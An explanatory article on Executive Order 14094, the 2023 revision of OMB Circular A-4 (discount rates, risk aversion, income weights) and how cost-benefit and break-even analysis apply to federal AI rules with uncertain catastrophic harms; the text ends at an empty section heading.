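# Executive Order 14094, the 2023 Circular A-4 and cost-benefit analysis of AI rules

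## Regulatory review before 2023 and the order of April 2023

Federal agencies in the United States write rules that have the force of law, such as air pollution limits and car safety standards. Before an agency publishes an important rule, it sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. For rules with large economic effects, the agency must also publish a regulatory analysis, which estimates the benefits and costs of the rule and its alternatives. Federal rules on artificial intelligence go through the same process. In April 2023, President Joe Biden changed the tests that decide which rules OIRA reviews and which need the full analysis. That November, OMB rewrote Circular A-4, its instructions for the analysis. President Donald Trump undid both changes in early 2025.

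### How a rule passes through OIRA

Congress created OIRA in 1980 to oversee government paperwork, and a year later President Ronald Reagan issued an executive order giving it the power to review the substance of rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*. President Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order with *Executive Order 12866* (1993), which still governs the review process.

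An agency begins by giving OIRA a list of the rules it is planning, marking those it considers "significant regulatory actions". OIRA then has ten working days to add rules the agency left unmarked. Section 3(f) of the 1993 order contains four tests, and a rule that meets any one of them is significant:

- 3(f)(1): an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year, or material harm to the economy, a sector of it, jobs, the environment, public health or safety, or other levels of government
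- 3(f)(2): a serious conflict with another agency's action
- 3(f)(3): a material change to the budgetary impact of grants, loans, fees or entitlements
- 3(f)(4): "novel legal or policy issues"

For each significant rule, the agency sends OIRA the draft text, an explanation of why the rule is needed, and an assessment of its costs and benefits. OIRA circulates the draft to other departments and White House offices and passes their comments and edits back to the agency. Richard Revesz, who ran OIRA for the last two years of the Biden administration, said in a lecture that disagreements staff cannot settle go up to senior officials and, if need be, to the President (Revesz 2024, *Managing Regulatory Review in the Biden Administration*).

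OIRA normally has 90 days to review a rule. The director of OMB can extend the period once, by up to 30 days, and the agency head can ask for more time. If OIRA sends a rule back for further work, it must explain why in writing. The agency generally cannot publish the rule until OIRA finishes, waives review or lets the deadline pass. After publication, the agency must identify the changes that OIRA suggested.

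The White House's 1993 order excluded rules on military and foreign affairs functions from this process, except those on procurement and trade in non-defense goods. It also exempted the rules of independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, from review. The agencies' exemption lasted until April 2025, when OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) required them to begin full compliance.

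### What a regulatory analysis contains

A rule that meets the first test, called a section 3(f)(1) rule, requires much more than the basic assessment. The agency must present its analysis of the expected benefits and costs, with numbers where feasible. It must do the same for reasonable alternatives, including ones that involve no regulation, and explain why it prefers its own plan. The 1993 order requires "a reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs. Agencies may count effects that are hard to measure, so measured benefits need not exceed measured costs. If a statute prescribes another basis for the decision, the agency must follow the statute.

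The costs and benefits of a rule rarely fall in the same year, so analysts reduce future amounts by a yearly percentage, called the discount rate, to compare them with present ones. At rate r, a benefit B arriving in t years is worth B/(1 + r)^t today. Avoiding $1 million of damage 50 years from now is therefore worth about $228,000 today at 3 percent and about $34,000 at 7 percent. The choice of rate makes little difference for a rule whose benefits arrive next year, but for one whose benefits arrive in two generations, it can determine whether they exceed the costs.

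Other benefits have no agreed dollar value, or depend on an event whose probability nobody knows. For these, an agency can use break-even analysis, also called threshold analysis, to work out how large or how likely the unmeasured benefit would have to be for the rule to justify its cost. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year and might prevent a disaster costing $10 billion. Since $50 million/$10 billion = 0.005, the rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by half a percentage point. The agency still has to judge whether a reduction of that size is believable.

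OMB set out its instructions for regulatory analysis in Circular A-4, a 48-page document issued in September 2003. Agencies had to compute net benefits twice, using discount rates of 3 percent and 7 percent. The lower rate represented how people trade consumption now for consumption later, which OMB estimated from the return on long-term government bonds. The higher rate represented the average pre-tax return on private capital, which society gives up when a rule displaces investment. The choice of rate affects estimated net benefits even over ordinary periods. *Reviewing the Biden Administration’s Latest Update to Regulatory Review* (2023), from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, found that a hypothetical rule from OIRA had net benefits of $131.9 million at 3 percent and $111.55 million at 7 percent.

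For rules with important effects across generations, agencies could add a sensitivity test at a lower but still positive discount rate, alongside the two standard calculations. OMB noted that estimates from the 1990s of a suitable rate ranged from 1 to 3 percent.

The 2003 circular called for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty, with probabilities for the possible outcomes, when a rule's economic effects reached $1 billion a year. When OMB introduced the circular to agencies, it listed this among the significant changes from its earlier guidance and warned that it might return a rule whose analysis was inadequate. For smaller rules, a discussion in words or a few recalculations under different assumptions could often be enough. A rule against a large danger could therefore fall below the $1 billion threshold because nobody had estimated the danger in dollars.

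Finally, agencies were generally to assume risk neutrality. Under that assumption, a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $100 million, although many people would pay more than $100 million to avoid the gamble. An agency could make a different assumption if it explained why.

### Richard Revesz before OIRA

These instructions stood for twenty years. On his first day in office, Biden ordered a review of them in the White House's *Modernizing Regulatory Review* (2021), a memorandum that asked OMB to recommend improvements to the whole regulatory review process. He wanted a revised Circular A-4 that reflected newer economics and science, fully accounted for benefits hard to quantify, and had no harmful "anti-regulatory or deregulatory effects". An order followed more than two years later, and OIRA had no Senate-confirmed head for most of that time.

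Revesz, whom Biden nominated in September 2022, was a law professor at New York University and the founder of its Institute for Policy Integrity. He had written several books on how government can measure the costs and benefits of its rules, according to a notice carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists. He had also criticized the office he was to run. In *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, Bagley and Revesz (2006) complained that OMB had never taken up the job of harmonizing different agencies' work and had "doggedly clung to its original cost-reduction mission".

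Two years later Revesz and the legal scholar Michael Livermore published *Retaking Rationality*, a book aimed largely at environmentalists and other supporters of regulation. Many of them saw cost-benefit analysis as a way to block rules and refused to engage with it. Revesz and Livermore argued that this refusal had left the method to regulation's opponents, who had built their own biases into it. They thought supporters should learn the method and correct it, because a fair analysis would often favor stricter protection. Revesz quoted the book in his 2024 lecture, where he again called cost-benefit analysis both inevitable and desirable, because a government taking an important step will want to know the consequences and needs analytic tools to find out. He argued that good analysis guards against rules that are too weak as well as rules that are too strict.

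The Senate confirmed Revesz in December 2022. A law professor quoted by Hijazi, in *New Regulation Head Revesz Seen as Most Progressive Rules Czar*, expected him to be the office's most progressive director yet on environmental policy. As administrator, he also described the office's history somewhat differently. The 2006 article traced centralized review to a "Reagan-era desire to minimize regulatory costs". By 2024 Revesz was saying it was wrong to treat review as a sudden Reagan invention, and he pointed to precursors under Franklin Roosevelt, Richard Nixon and Jimmy Carter. The later account is well supported, since much of Reagan's order mirrored Carter's. It also suited an administrator who was asking progressives to trust the office. Bogardus (2025), in *Meet the man who changed Biden’s regs game*, recalled that the office had been known as a place where good rules went to die, a reputation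 Revesz had set out to change.

### The threshold in Executive Order 14094

Biden signed *Executive Order 14094* (2023) on April 6, 2023. It reaffirmed the 1993 order and was the first presidential order to amend it since 2007, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), a research center at George Washington University.

Section 1 raised the threshold in section 3(f)(1) from $100 million to $200 million a year and had OIRA adjust it every three years for changes in gross domestic product (GDP). *Implementation of Modernizing Regulatory Review Executive Order* (Revesz 2023), a memo to agencies issued the same day, sets out the counting rules. Benefits, costs or transfers could each meet the threshold, but an agency could not add them together. A rule with $120 million in benefits and $120 million in costs therefore fell short. One with $250 million in benefits and $100 million in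 costs qualified, even though its net benefit was only $150 million. Indirect effects and effects without a dollar value were also relevant, and the same test applied to rules that repealed older ones.

The order indexed the threshold to nominal GDP, which rises with real growth as well as with prices. For 2029 the formula would have been $200 million × (GDP in 2028/GDP in 2022). OIRA was to make the first adjustment in 2026, but Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order 14094*), and the threshold returned to $100 million.

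Inflation was the simplest argument for the change. The American Action Forum reported that Revesz said at a discussion on April 11 that $200 million was roughly what $100 million had been worth in 1993, and consumer prices had about doubled since then. The argument is stronger when measured from 1978, because the $100 million figure goes back to Carter's order of that year, as Revesz pointed out. $100 million in 1978 was worth well over $400 million in 2023, so after inflation the new threshold still covered much smaller rules than Carter's had.

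The other argument was about staff time. OIRA had fewer than 50 professional staff, and Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* counts 554 completed reviews in 2024. Agencies also spend months writing a full analysis. Revesz wanted that effort to go where analysis was more likely to improve the decision.

Critics replied that fewer rules would get a thorough review, and they were right about the direction of the change. Revesz himself told agencies to expect fewer section 3(f)(1) reviews and fewer full analyses. *Beware*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, objected to the new threshold and to the way it would rise with GDP. The American Action Forum accepted that the increase might have merit in principle but worried about how OIRA would apply it. It pointed to two proposed vehicle-emission rules, with costs and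 benefits in the billions, that OIRA did not appear to have put in the top category. Those rules far exceeded both the old $100 million threshold and the new $200 million one, so leaving them out would have been a failure to apply the test rather than a result of raising the threshold. The Environmental Protection Agency published a draft regulatory analysis with each proposal in any case.

The loss from the higher threshold was probably modest, because most section 3(f)(1) rules have effects far above $200 million. The change mainly affected rules with effects between $100 million and $200 million. The Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn rules whether or not they are "major", kept its $100 million threshold for major rules. A 1995 law on mandates that impose costs on states and businesses also kept its $100 million threshold, which is adjusted for inflation.

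### The new wording of section 3(f)(4)

The amendment to the fourth test drew less attention. Its two versions compare as follows.

| | 1993 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of issue | "novel legal or policy issues" | "legal or policy issues" |
| Reason for review | The issues arise from "legal mandates", the President's priorities or the order's principles | Review "would meaningfully further" the President's priorities or the order's principles |
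| Who decides | The agency marks the rule, and OIRA can add or waive it | The OIRA Administrator, who must have "specifically authorized" the designation "in each case" |

Revesz presented these edits as clarifications. He wrote that "novel" was unclear and that "legal mandates" was redundant beside "legal issues". He thought the Administrator should decide because the Administrator is best placed to know the President's priorities. The Administrator could delegate the decision only to a senior policy official within OIRA. Revesz expected fewer rules to qualify.

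Rules below the dollar threshold have historically made up 60 to 80 percent of what OIRA reviews, and career analysts had routinely settled most of those designations. Under the new text, a rule that could qualify for review only under section 3(f)(4) was not reviewed unless a political appointee, or that appointee's senior deputy, decided it should be.

For a low-cost rule on a new technology, the change to the novelty criterion could matter more than the increase in the monetary threshold from $100 million to $200 million. For example, a rule might require the few companies that build the largest AI models to report the results of their safety tests. Compliance might cost several million dollars a year, and the benefit, some reduction in the chance of a serious accident, might have no dollar value. Such a rule could easily fall below both thresholds. Under the 1993 text, it would very likely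 have gone to OIRA anyway, because a first rule on a new technology almost always raises a novel issue. After April 2023, novelty alone was no longer enough. Unless the Administrator authorized review or another test applied, the agency could publish the rule without other departments reviewing it through OIRA, and without having to give OIRA any assessment of its costs and benefits.

It is hard to say how often this would have happened with AI. An Administrator who cared about the subject could authorize review every time, and Revesz named artificial intelligence among the Biden initiatives that needed coordination between agencies. Dropping "novel" also allowed review of rules on old but important questions. Under either text, a rule that qualified for review only through section 3(f)(4) needed just the basic assessment, not a full regulatory analysis. The amendment made review of small,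 unusual rules depend on who was Administrator and what that person thought the President wanted.

### Public participation, OIRA meetings and the call for a new circular

Under Section 2 of the White House's 2023 order, agencies were to seek out people affected by their plans, including "underserved communities", and make it easier to petition for a new rule or the repeal of an existing one. OIRA was to consider tools for handling mass comments, falsely attributed comments and comments written by AI.

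The section also changed the meetings at which outsiders can talk to OIRA about a rule under review. Well-funded groups had long made heavy use of these meetings. OIRA was to help newcomers request them, discourage repeat requests on the same rule, combine similar requests and publish data on who attended. Its draft guidance gave priority to people who had not taken part in the previous three years and limited each requester to one meeting per stage of a rule. The American Action Forum thought reducing repetition had some use but feared that technical rules need several meetings with the people who know the details. The final guidance added an online request system and a how-to video, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site.

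The day Biden signed the order, Revesz (2023) defended it in a White House post, *Strengthening Our Regulatory System for the 21st Century*. He argued that parts of the review process had not been updated since the 1990s, while economics and science had moved on. He wrote that the higher threshold would return the number of rules under closer review to the levels of earlier administrations. He said the aim was "getting regulations right", not having more or fewer of them.

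Section 3 gave OMB one year to revise the 2003 circular, working through OIRA and consulting the Council of Economic Advisers and the agencies. Regulatory analysis also had to recognize "distributive impacts and equity", meaning who benefits and who bears the costs, as far as practicable and lawful. OMB released a draft the same day as the order. It was 91 pages long, almost twice the size of the 2003 version by the GW Regulatory Studies Center's count. OIRA took public comments until June 20, had the draft peer-reviewed, and completed the new circular on November 9, 2023.

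## What the November 2023 Circular A-4 changed

OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) replaced the 2003 version. It kept the basic method of comparing the world with the rule to the world without it. The main changes were to how agencies value distant or uncertain effects and whose gains and losses they count.

Nine outside experts reviewed the April draft for OMB in separate reports, collected in *Individual Peer Reviewer Comments on Proposed OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"* (Aldy, Blomquist and colleagues, 2023). The economist Joseph Aldy called the draft a quality document that generally reflected the academic literature, but he and most of the others objected to at least one of its main choices.

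### The 2 percent discount rate

The 2023 Circular A-4 replaced the 2003 default discount rates of 3 and 7 percent with a single default of 2 percent for effects within the next 30 years. In an appendix, OMB (2023) showed how it calculated the rate. It started with the average yield on ten-year Treasury securities after inflation from 1993 to 2022. For 2003 onward, it used Treasury bonds whose value rises with the consumer price index (CPI). For earlier years, it subtracted CPI inflation from the yield on ordinary ten-year notes. The average was 1.7 percent. OMB then added 0.3 percentage points to switch to the price index for personal consumption expenditures, which usually rises a little more slowly than the CPI, bringing the total to 2.0 percent.

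As in 2003, the Circular bases the discount rate on government bonds, because they let people move consumption from now to later at almost no risk. In its *Preamble* (2023), which accompanied the April draft, OMB calculated that the old method would have given only 1.4 percent for 1993 to 2022. Lower interest rates therefore account for the whole drop from 3 percent, and the new choice of data raised the estimate. Starting the average in 1968 instead would include the high real rates of the 1980s and give between 2.0 and 2.75 percent, depending on the measure of inflation.

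The April draft had proposed 1.7 percent, without the final adjustment. None of the reviewers asked for a lower default, and several thought the decimal implied more precision than the evidence allowed. Kenneth Gillingham and Kip Viscusi suggested 2 percent, while Joseph Cordes, Scott Farrow and William Pizer leaned toward 3 percent. Glenn Blomquist wanted at least double the proposed rate. Christina Romer, who had chaired President Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, argued that loose monetary policy had held bond yields down for much of the previous 15 years. OMB had already pointed out that real rates began falling two decades before the 2007 recession. The timing shows that crisis policy did not start the decline, but not how much later policy added to it.

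Most of the reviewers also wanted agencies to show results at more than one rate. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, warned that a single rate would convey false certainty, and thought keeping 3 percent as an option would make new analyses comparable with old ones. Gillingham defended the draft's structure and advised against going back to 3 and 7 percent. Outside the review, Resources for the Future's *Comments to OMB on the Proposed Revisions to Circular A-4* called the revision an essential step after two decades of change in financial markets and economics. The Institute for Policy Integrity, which Revesz had founded, also backed the draft's approach and asked for even lower rates for environmental goods, which it expected to rise in relative value.

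The final circular changed the discount rate to 2.0 percent but kept a single default. It also required agencies to publish the undiscounted benefits and costs for each year. Romer had called such figures essential because they let anyone repeat the calculation at another rate. But most readers will look only at the headline number, which used OMB's rate.

### A shadow price in place of the 7 percent rate

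The 7 percent rate was OMB's allowance for displaced investment, but applying it to a whole analysis shrinks every future benefit, even those unrelated to investment, because some of the costs might have fallen on capital. Often nobody knows how much capital a rule displaces. OMB gave the example of a rule that makes power companies cut sulfur dioxide emissions. A company might pay for the equipment by cancelling other projects, or it might raise prices, so its customers consume less.

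The 2023 circular recommended a different correction, called the shadow price of capital. The analyst multiplies any effect on investment by a factor that converts it into equivalent consumption, then discounts everything at the 2 percent rate. Where a rule has substantial effects on capital, OMB suggested testing factors of 1.0 and 1.2. A factor of 1.0 applies if foreign investors replace whatever capital the rule uses up, and 1.2 applies if the economy has no foreign capital.

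OMB illustrated this with a rule that costs $100 million in its first year and brings benefits of $50 million a year for five years. With a factor of 1.0, its net benefit is $137.6 million. If all the costs fall on capital and the factor is 1.2, the net benefit drops to $118.0 million. If all the benefits fall on capital instead, it rises to $184.8 million.

The two methods give very different results for distant effects. Raising the discount rate from 2 to 7 percent cuts the present value of a benefit 100 years away by a factor of about 120, while a shadow price of 1.2 raises the costs that fall on capital by a fifth.

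The shadow price had support from groups that usually disagree about regulation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, in *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget on the proposed draft*, agreed that the 2003 circular had handled capital incorrectly and that a shadow price was the right tool. But it rejected OMB's range of values and wanted OMB to admit that any choice of social discount rate is normative. OMB took the upper value from a 2023 working paper that Pizer, one of its reviewers, had written with Richard Newell and Brian Prest. Resources for the Future's *The Shadow Price of Capital* noted that economists prefer the approach but analysts rarely use it. Agencies would have needed to learn how to estimate which effects fall on capital, or report a range.

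### Why the rate falls over time

The longest Treasury bonds run for 30 years, so markets give no direct guide to the discount rate for later periods. OMB published a schedule of rates for those periods that starts at 2.0 percent and falls in steps to 1.1 percent for the years 2164 to 2172.

The decline comes from averaging present values across uncertain rates, not from a forecast that interest rates will fall. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1 percent or 3 percent. A $1 trillion loss in 100 years is then worth either $370 billion or $52 billion today, an average of $211 billion. Discounting at the average rate of 2 percent would give only $138 billion. The single rate that produces $211 billion is about 1.6 percent. Over 200 years, the equivalent rate falls to about 1.3 percent because the 3 percent case adds almost nothing to the average.

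OMB applied this idea with a statistical model of interest rates. Each year's rate is the sum of a slow, randomly drifting trend and a fluctuation that fades. Rates in the model cannot go below zero. OMB simulated 100,000 possible paths, averaged the discount factors across them, and calculated the yearly discount rates that would give the same averages. Because shocks to the trend are permanent, uncertainty builds up over the decades and the discount rate falls.

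These are the values in 2023 of a $1 trillion loss in 2123:

| Discount rate | Value in 2023 |
|---|---|
| 7 percent | $1.2 billion |
| 3 percent | $52 billion |
| 2 percent | $138 billion |
| OMB's declining schedule | $152 billion |

At this distance, the lower starting rate matters far more than the decline, which adds only about 10 percent. The decline has a larger effect on the same loss in 2172, which comes to about $80 billion under the schedule, compared with $52 billion at a constant 2 percent. Cordes cautioned that the shape of such a schedule depends heavily on the assumed distribution of future rates.

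OMB also described an ethical case for lower long-term rates. Future people cannot take part in decisions that affect them, and some philosophers and economists think it is wrong to give their welfare less weight. Even on that view, a dollar may be worth less to them if they are richer. Agencies could build their own schedule of rates using the Ramsey formula, r = ρ + ηg, where r is the discount rate, ρ is the discount on future welfare itself, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. With ρ at zero, η at 1.4 and growth of 1.5 percent, the rate is 2.1 percent. If a catastrophe made people steadily poorer, g would be negative and so would the rate.

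### Uncertain effects and worst cases

A discount rate matters only if the agency counts the effect. OMB told agencies not to exclude an effect "simply because its estimation is highly uncertain". Leaving it out amounts to valuing it at zero, and a rough estimate will often be more accurate. A few sentences later, OMB asked analysts to be "particularly careful when interpreting effects that are highly speculative". It gave no test there for distinguishing highly uncertain effects from highly speculative ones, so an agency facing a new kind of danger could find support for either including it or playing it down.

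The circular offered methods of increasing difficulty for analyzing uncertainty. An analyst could describe the main uncertainties in words, or vary one assumption at a time to find the "switch point" at which a rule stops being worthwhile. For a fuller analysis, the analyst would assign probabilities, if necessary by surveying experts, and combine them in a computer simulation. If nobody could estimate the probabilities, the agency could present several scenarios and discuss which seemed more likely. OMB kept the $1 billion threshold for formal probabilistic analysis. For rules with benefits or costs between $200 million and $1 billion a year, it asked for "appropriately rigorous approaches".

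OMB considered worst-case analysis of limited use because it does not show the full range of outcomes and their probabilities. Viscusi likewise urged agencies to rely on the mean risk rather than the upper bound. Their concern is reasonable, since an agency cannot weigh a scenario against a cost without some idea of how likely the scenario is. But the choice of central estimate then becomes important, because OMB listed both the mean and the median as acceptable summaries, and only the mean reflects the risk of a rare disaster. For example, a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion has a mean loss of $100 million and a median loss of zero.

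In April, OMB had asked the public how to improve the analysis of "low-probability, high-consequence events", such as major oil spills. The final Circular's chapter on uncertainty has no separate section on these events, but it warns that people often misjudge small changes in small probabilities and that it is hard to learn what they would pay to avoid unprecedented risks. It also encourages agencies to consider the value of acting early against irreversible harm, since waiting for better information can remove the option to prevent it.

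### Certainty equivalents

In the new circular, OMB dropped the general assumption of risk neutrality and asked agencies to account for risk aversion where practicable and appropriate, preferably with certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that people value as much as an uncertain gain or loss. OMB gave the example of a rule that makes fires less likely. If building owners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to receive in claims, the difference shows how much they dislike the risk. An agency can add that difference to the expected fire losses.

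Where no insurance market or survey exists, an agency can use a formula. Footnote 149 of the circular gives one for a policy that changes a person's income in a single year. It produces a number by which to multiply the expected loss:

multiplier = ([p × α^(1−ε) + (1 − p)]^(1/(1−ε)) − 1) / (p × α − p)

In this formula, p is the probability of the loss and α is the share of income left afterward. The elasticity, ε, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. OMB pointed to a default of 1.4, which it had chosen for weighting benefits by income, and noted that estimates of risk aversion vary. For a 1 percent chance of loss, the formula gives these results:

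| Share of income lost | Multiplier | Share of income a person would pay to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 1.02 | 0.03 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.59 | 0.8 percent |
| 90 percent | 4.1 | 3.7 percent |
| 99 percent | 12 | 12 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 56 | 56 percent |

The adjustment hardly matters for small losses, and OMB accepted risk neutrality for rules with modest effects on each person. It can change the result of an analysis when losses are severe. As the loss approaches 100 percent, the multiplier approaches 100, and the person in the formula would give up nearly all their income to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing everything.

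People do not behave this way. Workers accept small risks of death for higher pay, and agencies use evidence of that kind to set the value of a statistical life, the figure they apply to reductions in the risk of death. The formula fails because, when the elasticity is above 1, welfare falls without limit as income nears zero, so that one outcome outweighs all the others. With an elasticity of 0.7, the multiplier for a total loss would be only 3.3.

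An elasticity of 0.7 is within the published range. In the April preamble, OMB reached 1.4 by averaging nine studies, whose estimates ran from about 0.5 to 4. It acknowledged that a different selection would give a different average, and dropping only the study with the highest estimate lowers the average to about 1.1. The formula is therefore useful for losses that leave people with a substantial part of their income. For near-total losses, the result depends mostly on the analyst's assumptions. The formula also measures only income, so an agency would need another way to value deaths.

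The reviewers were wary of making this method standard. Gillingham wanted agencies to consult OIRA before using certainty equivalents and to treat most such results as secondary. Pizer thought risk neutrality was still reasonable for most analyses. Romer feared that the calculations would be too hard and might lead agencies to understate risk. He preferred a default discount rate that already included an adjustment for risk. Pizer proposed such a rate, 3 percent, which combined a 2 percent rate with about 1 percentage point for risk.

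OMB replied in the final text that raising the discount rate can adjust for risk in the wrong direction. Spending on pandemic preparedness yields its benefits when other things are going badly, which makes those benefits more valuable and calls for something like a lower rate. This is a good objection to applying a uniform premium to rules that prevent disasters, but it does not address Romer's point about difficulty. OMB allowed agencies that left risk out of their dollar estimates to describe it in words.

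### Future generations and people abroad

Under the 2023 circular, an analysis had to cover a long enough period to include all the important benefits and costs, as far as feasible. OMB told agencies not to end the period just before the net benefits were likely to change sign or the ranking of the alternatives was likely to change. It also said that growing uncertainty did not justify "artificially shortening" the period.

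Footnote 16 applies this to catastrophes. If a rule might prevent one, OMB wrote, it "may be appropriate" to consider the long-run effects on later generations as well as the harm to the people immediately affected. The footnote doesn't require this, but an agency that wanted to count the loss of future lives or prosperity could cite it in support. Combined with the lower long-term discount rates, this could make preventing such losses a large part of a rule's estimated benefits.

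For effects across borders, the usual focus remained on US citizens and residents, including citizens living overseas. Harm abroad could count indirectly if it reached them through trade, damage to ecosystems or US strategic interests. An agency could also include foreigners living abroad in its main estimate, particularly in four situations:

- Effects on foreigners are a useful stand-in for effects on Americans that are hard to estimate.
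- Effects on foreigners are a useful stand-in for national interests, such as security or diplomacy.
- Counting global effects may encourage other countries to regulate the same harm.
- Legal obligations require or support a global calculation.

An agency that counted benefits to foreigners generally had to count costs to foreigners too. It was also normally expected to give a separate figure for Americans, unless separating the two groups was impractical.

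The reviewers disagreed most sharply here over whose welfare US policy should serve. Viscusi argued that its purpose is to reflect the preferences of US citizens, not to promote welfare worldwide, so domestic benefits should always form the main estimate. Gillingham replied that a simple domestic figure misleads when it ignores how other countries respond to US action. A domestic estimate that captured foreign responses would satisfy both Viscusi's principle and Gillingham's concern, but such estimates barely exist. OMB had concluded in 2021 that available models could not reasonably separate the domestic effects of greenhouse gases from the global ones.

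### Income weights

The new circular also let agencies give more weight to dollars gained or lost by poorer people. The weight for a group was its median income divided by the national median, raised to the power of −1.4. Compared with a dollar at the national median, a dollar counted about 2.6 times as much for a group on half that income and about 0.4 times as much for a group on twice that income. An agency could make the weighted result its main estimate if it was at least as informative as the unweighted one, but it had to publish both.

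Aldy called this "a solution in search of a problem". Agencies already use the same value of a statistical life for rich and poor. He and his colleagues had examined nearly 50 analyses of Clean Air Act rules and found none that valued an outcome according to income. Gillingham supported weighting as an option but, like Blomquist and Pizer, did not want it used for the main estimate. OMB kept the option and told agencies not to weight the value of a statistical life a second time.

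### The final text and its effective dates

Xie, in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, recorded the discount rate's move from 1.7 to 2.0 percent and found that the recommendations on income weights had survived. Viscusi, a former reviewer, complained in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* that the new rate was the only significant change after an extensive review. His complaint is fair about the main estimates, since most reviewers had wanted several discount rates and had opposed using weighted results as the main figure. But it does not mean that the reviewers rejected the project. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, still thought an update was justified, with caveats.

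The circular applied from March 1, 2024, to analyses of proposed rules and of interim final and direct final rules, which agencies issue without first going through the usual proposal stage. It applied to other final rules from January 1, 2025, or earlier if it had already covered the proposed version. Agencies could therefore use the 2003 instructions to complete many rules they had proposed before March 2024. The January 2025 date came shortly before Trump undid the change.

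## Applying cost-benefit analysis to AI rules with uncertain harms

An agency can usually estimate what companies will spend to comply with an AI rule, because it can count the companies affected and the staff hours they will need, and most of the spending comes soon. The harms that the rule might prevent are often much harder to estimate. Errors by medical software leave records that an analyst can count, but other harms, such as a biological attack made possible by AI, may have no track record and no agreed probability or price. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, noted that no public regulatory analysis had tried to value the prevention of bioterrorism or the regulation of hostile AI.

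OMB had already advised agencies on AI rules in its November 2020 memorandum M-21-06. It told them to compare an AI system's benefits and costs with those of whatever the system would replace, and to avoid standards so strict that the public would lose the benefits of AI.

### A break-even calculation for an AI rule

Suppose an AI rule costs $300 million a year and guards against a $1 trillion loss. Since $300 million / $1 trillion = 0.0003, the rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of that loss by 3 in 10,000.

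Whether that is plausible depends on how likely the loss is without the rule. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, the rule has to remove only 3 percent of the risk. If it is 1 in 1,000, the rule has to remove 30 percent. If it is 1 in 10,000, this benefit alone cannot cover the rule's cost, even if the rule eliminates the risk.

The calculation also works for deaths. Federal departments have recently valued a statistical life at roughly $13 million. At that figure, a disaster that kills 10 million people is a loss of $130 trillion, and the $300 million rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by about 2.3 in a million. No one could pay $130 trillion, which is about four times the yearly output of the United States. But the rule needs to prevent only about 23 expected deaths a year, and agencies often use the value of a statistical life for benefits of that size.

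The rule may also fail because companies evade it or because it targets the wrong danger. If it has a 1 in 10 chance of working, it must achieve ten times as much when it does. The last row of the table uses $600 trillion, the legal scholar Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" of the cost of human extinction, which Phillips-Robins cites.

| Assumed loss | Required cut in the yearly chance | Required cut when the rule works, if it has a 1 in 10 chance of working |
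|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 3 in 1,000 | 3 in 100 |
| $1 trillion | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 10 million deaths ($130 trillion) | 2.3 in 1 million | 23 in 1 million |
| $600 trillion | 0.5 in 1 million | 5 in 1 million |

For a harm a few years away, this result depends much less on the discount rate than on the assumed loss. A dollar five years from now is worth about 71 cents today at 7 percent, 86 cents at 3 percent and 91 cents at 2 percent. If the $1 trillion loss would come five years after the spending, the rule has to lower the chance of that loss by 4.2 in 10,000 at 7 percent, 3.5 in 10,000 at 3 percent or 3.3 in 10,000 at 2 percent. Moving from 7 to 2 percent lowers the requirement by about a fifth, while assuming 10 million deaths instead of a $1 trillion loss lowers it by more than 99 percent. For AI harms that might come within a few years, the 2023 circular's advice on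 uncertainty was more important than its new discount rate.

The cost is uncertain too, because a rule can delay useful products. If this rule also delayed AI services worth $3 billion a year, its total cost would be $3.3 billion, and it would have to reduce the chance of the $1 trillion loss by 33 in 10,000.

### Whether an agency can estimate an unknown probability

Scholars disagree about whether officials can sensibly estimate how much a rule would reduce a danger when nothing similar has happened before.

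Phillips-Robins argues that officials can't avoid estimating the probability of harms from AI. Following the economist Milton Friedman, he argues that people act as if they had assigned probabilities to events, even when they say they can't. For example, someone who takes the New York subway must think an attack that day is very unlikely. An official who decides against regulating AI is likewise acting as if the costs of regulation would exceed its benefits. Phillips-Robins concludes that officials should make their estimates openly and try to improve them.

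Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who ran OIRA under President Obama, disagrees in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). He accepts that choices reveal beliefs about probability but denies that this gives the beliefs any basis in evidence. He points out that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. He sees no basis for choosing among 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent as the probability that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years.

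The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because Sunstein thinks complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can often place a probability within a range, and that may be enough to decide. In his example, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The agency should go ahead even if it knows nothing about which figures in that range are more likely.

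If experts agree that the $300 million AI rule would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, its expected benefits exceed its cost across the whole range. If the range instead runs from zero to 1 in 100, the calculation can't show whether the benefits exceed the cost. Zero will often be a plausible lower limit for a new kind of AI rule, because nobody has tested whether it works. Sunstein also describes a technology whose costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion, and concludes that break-even analysis can't help in that case.

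### Scenarios and worst cases

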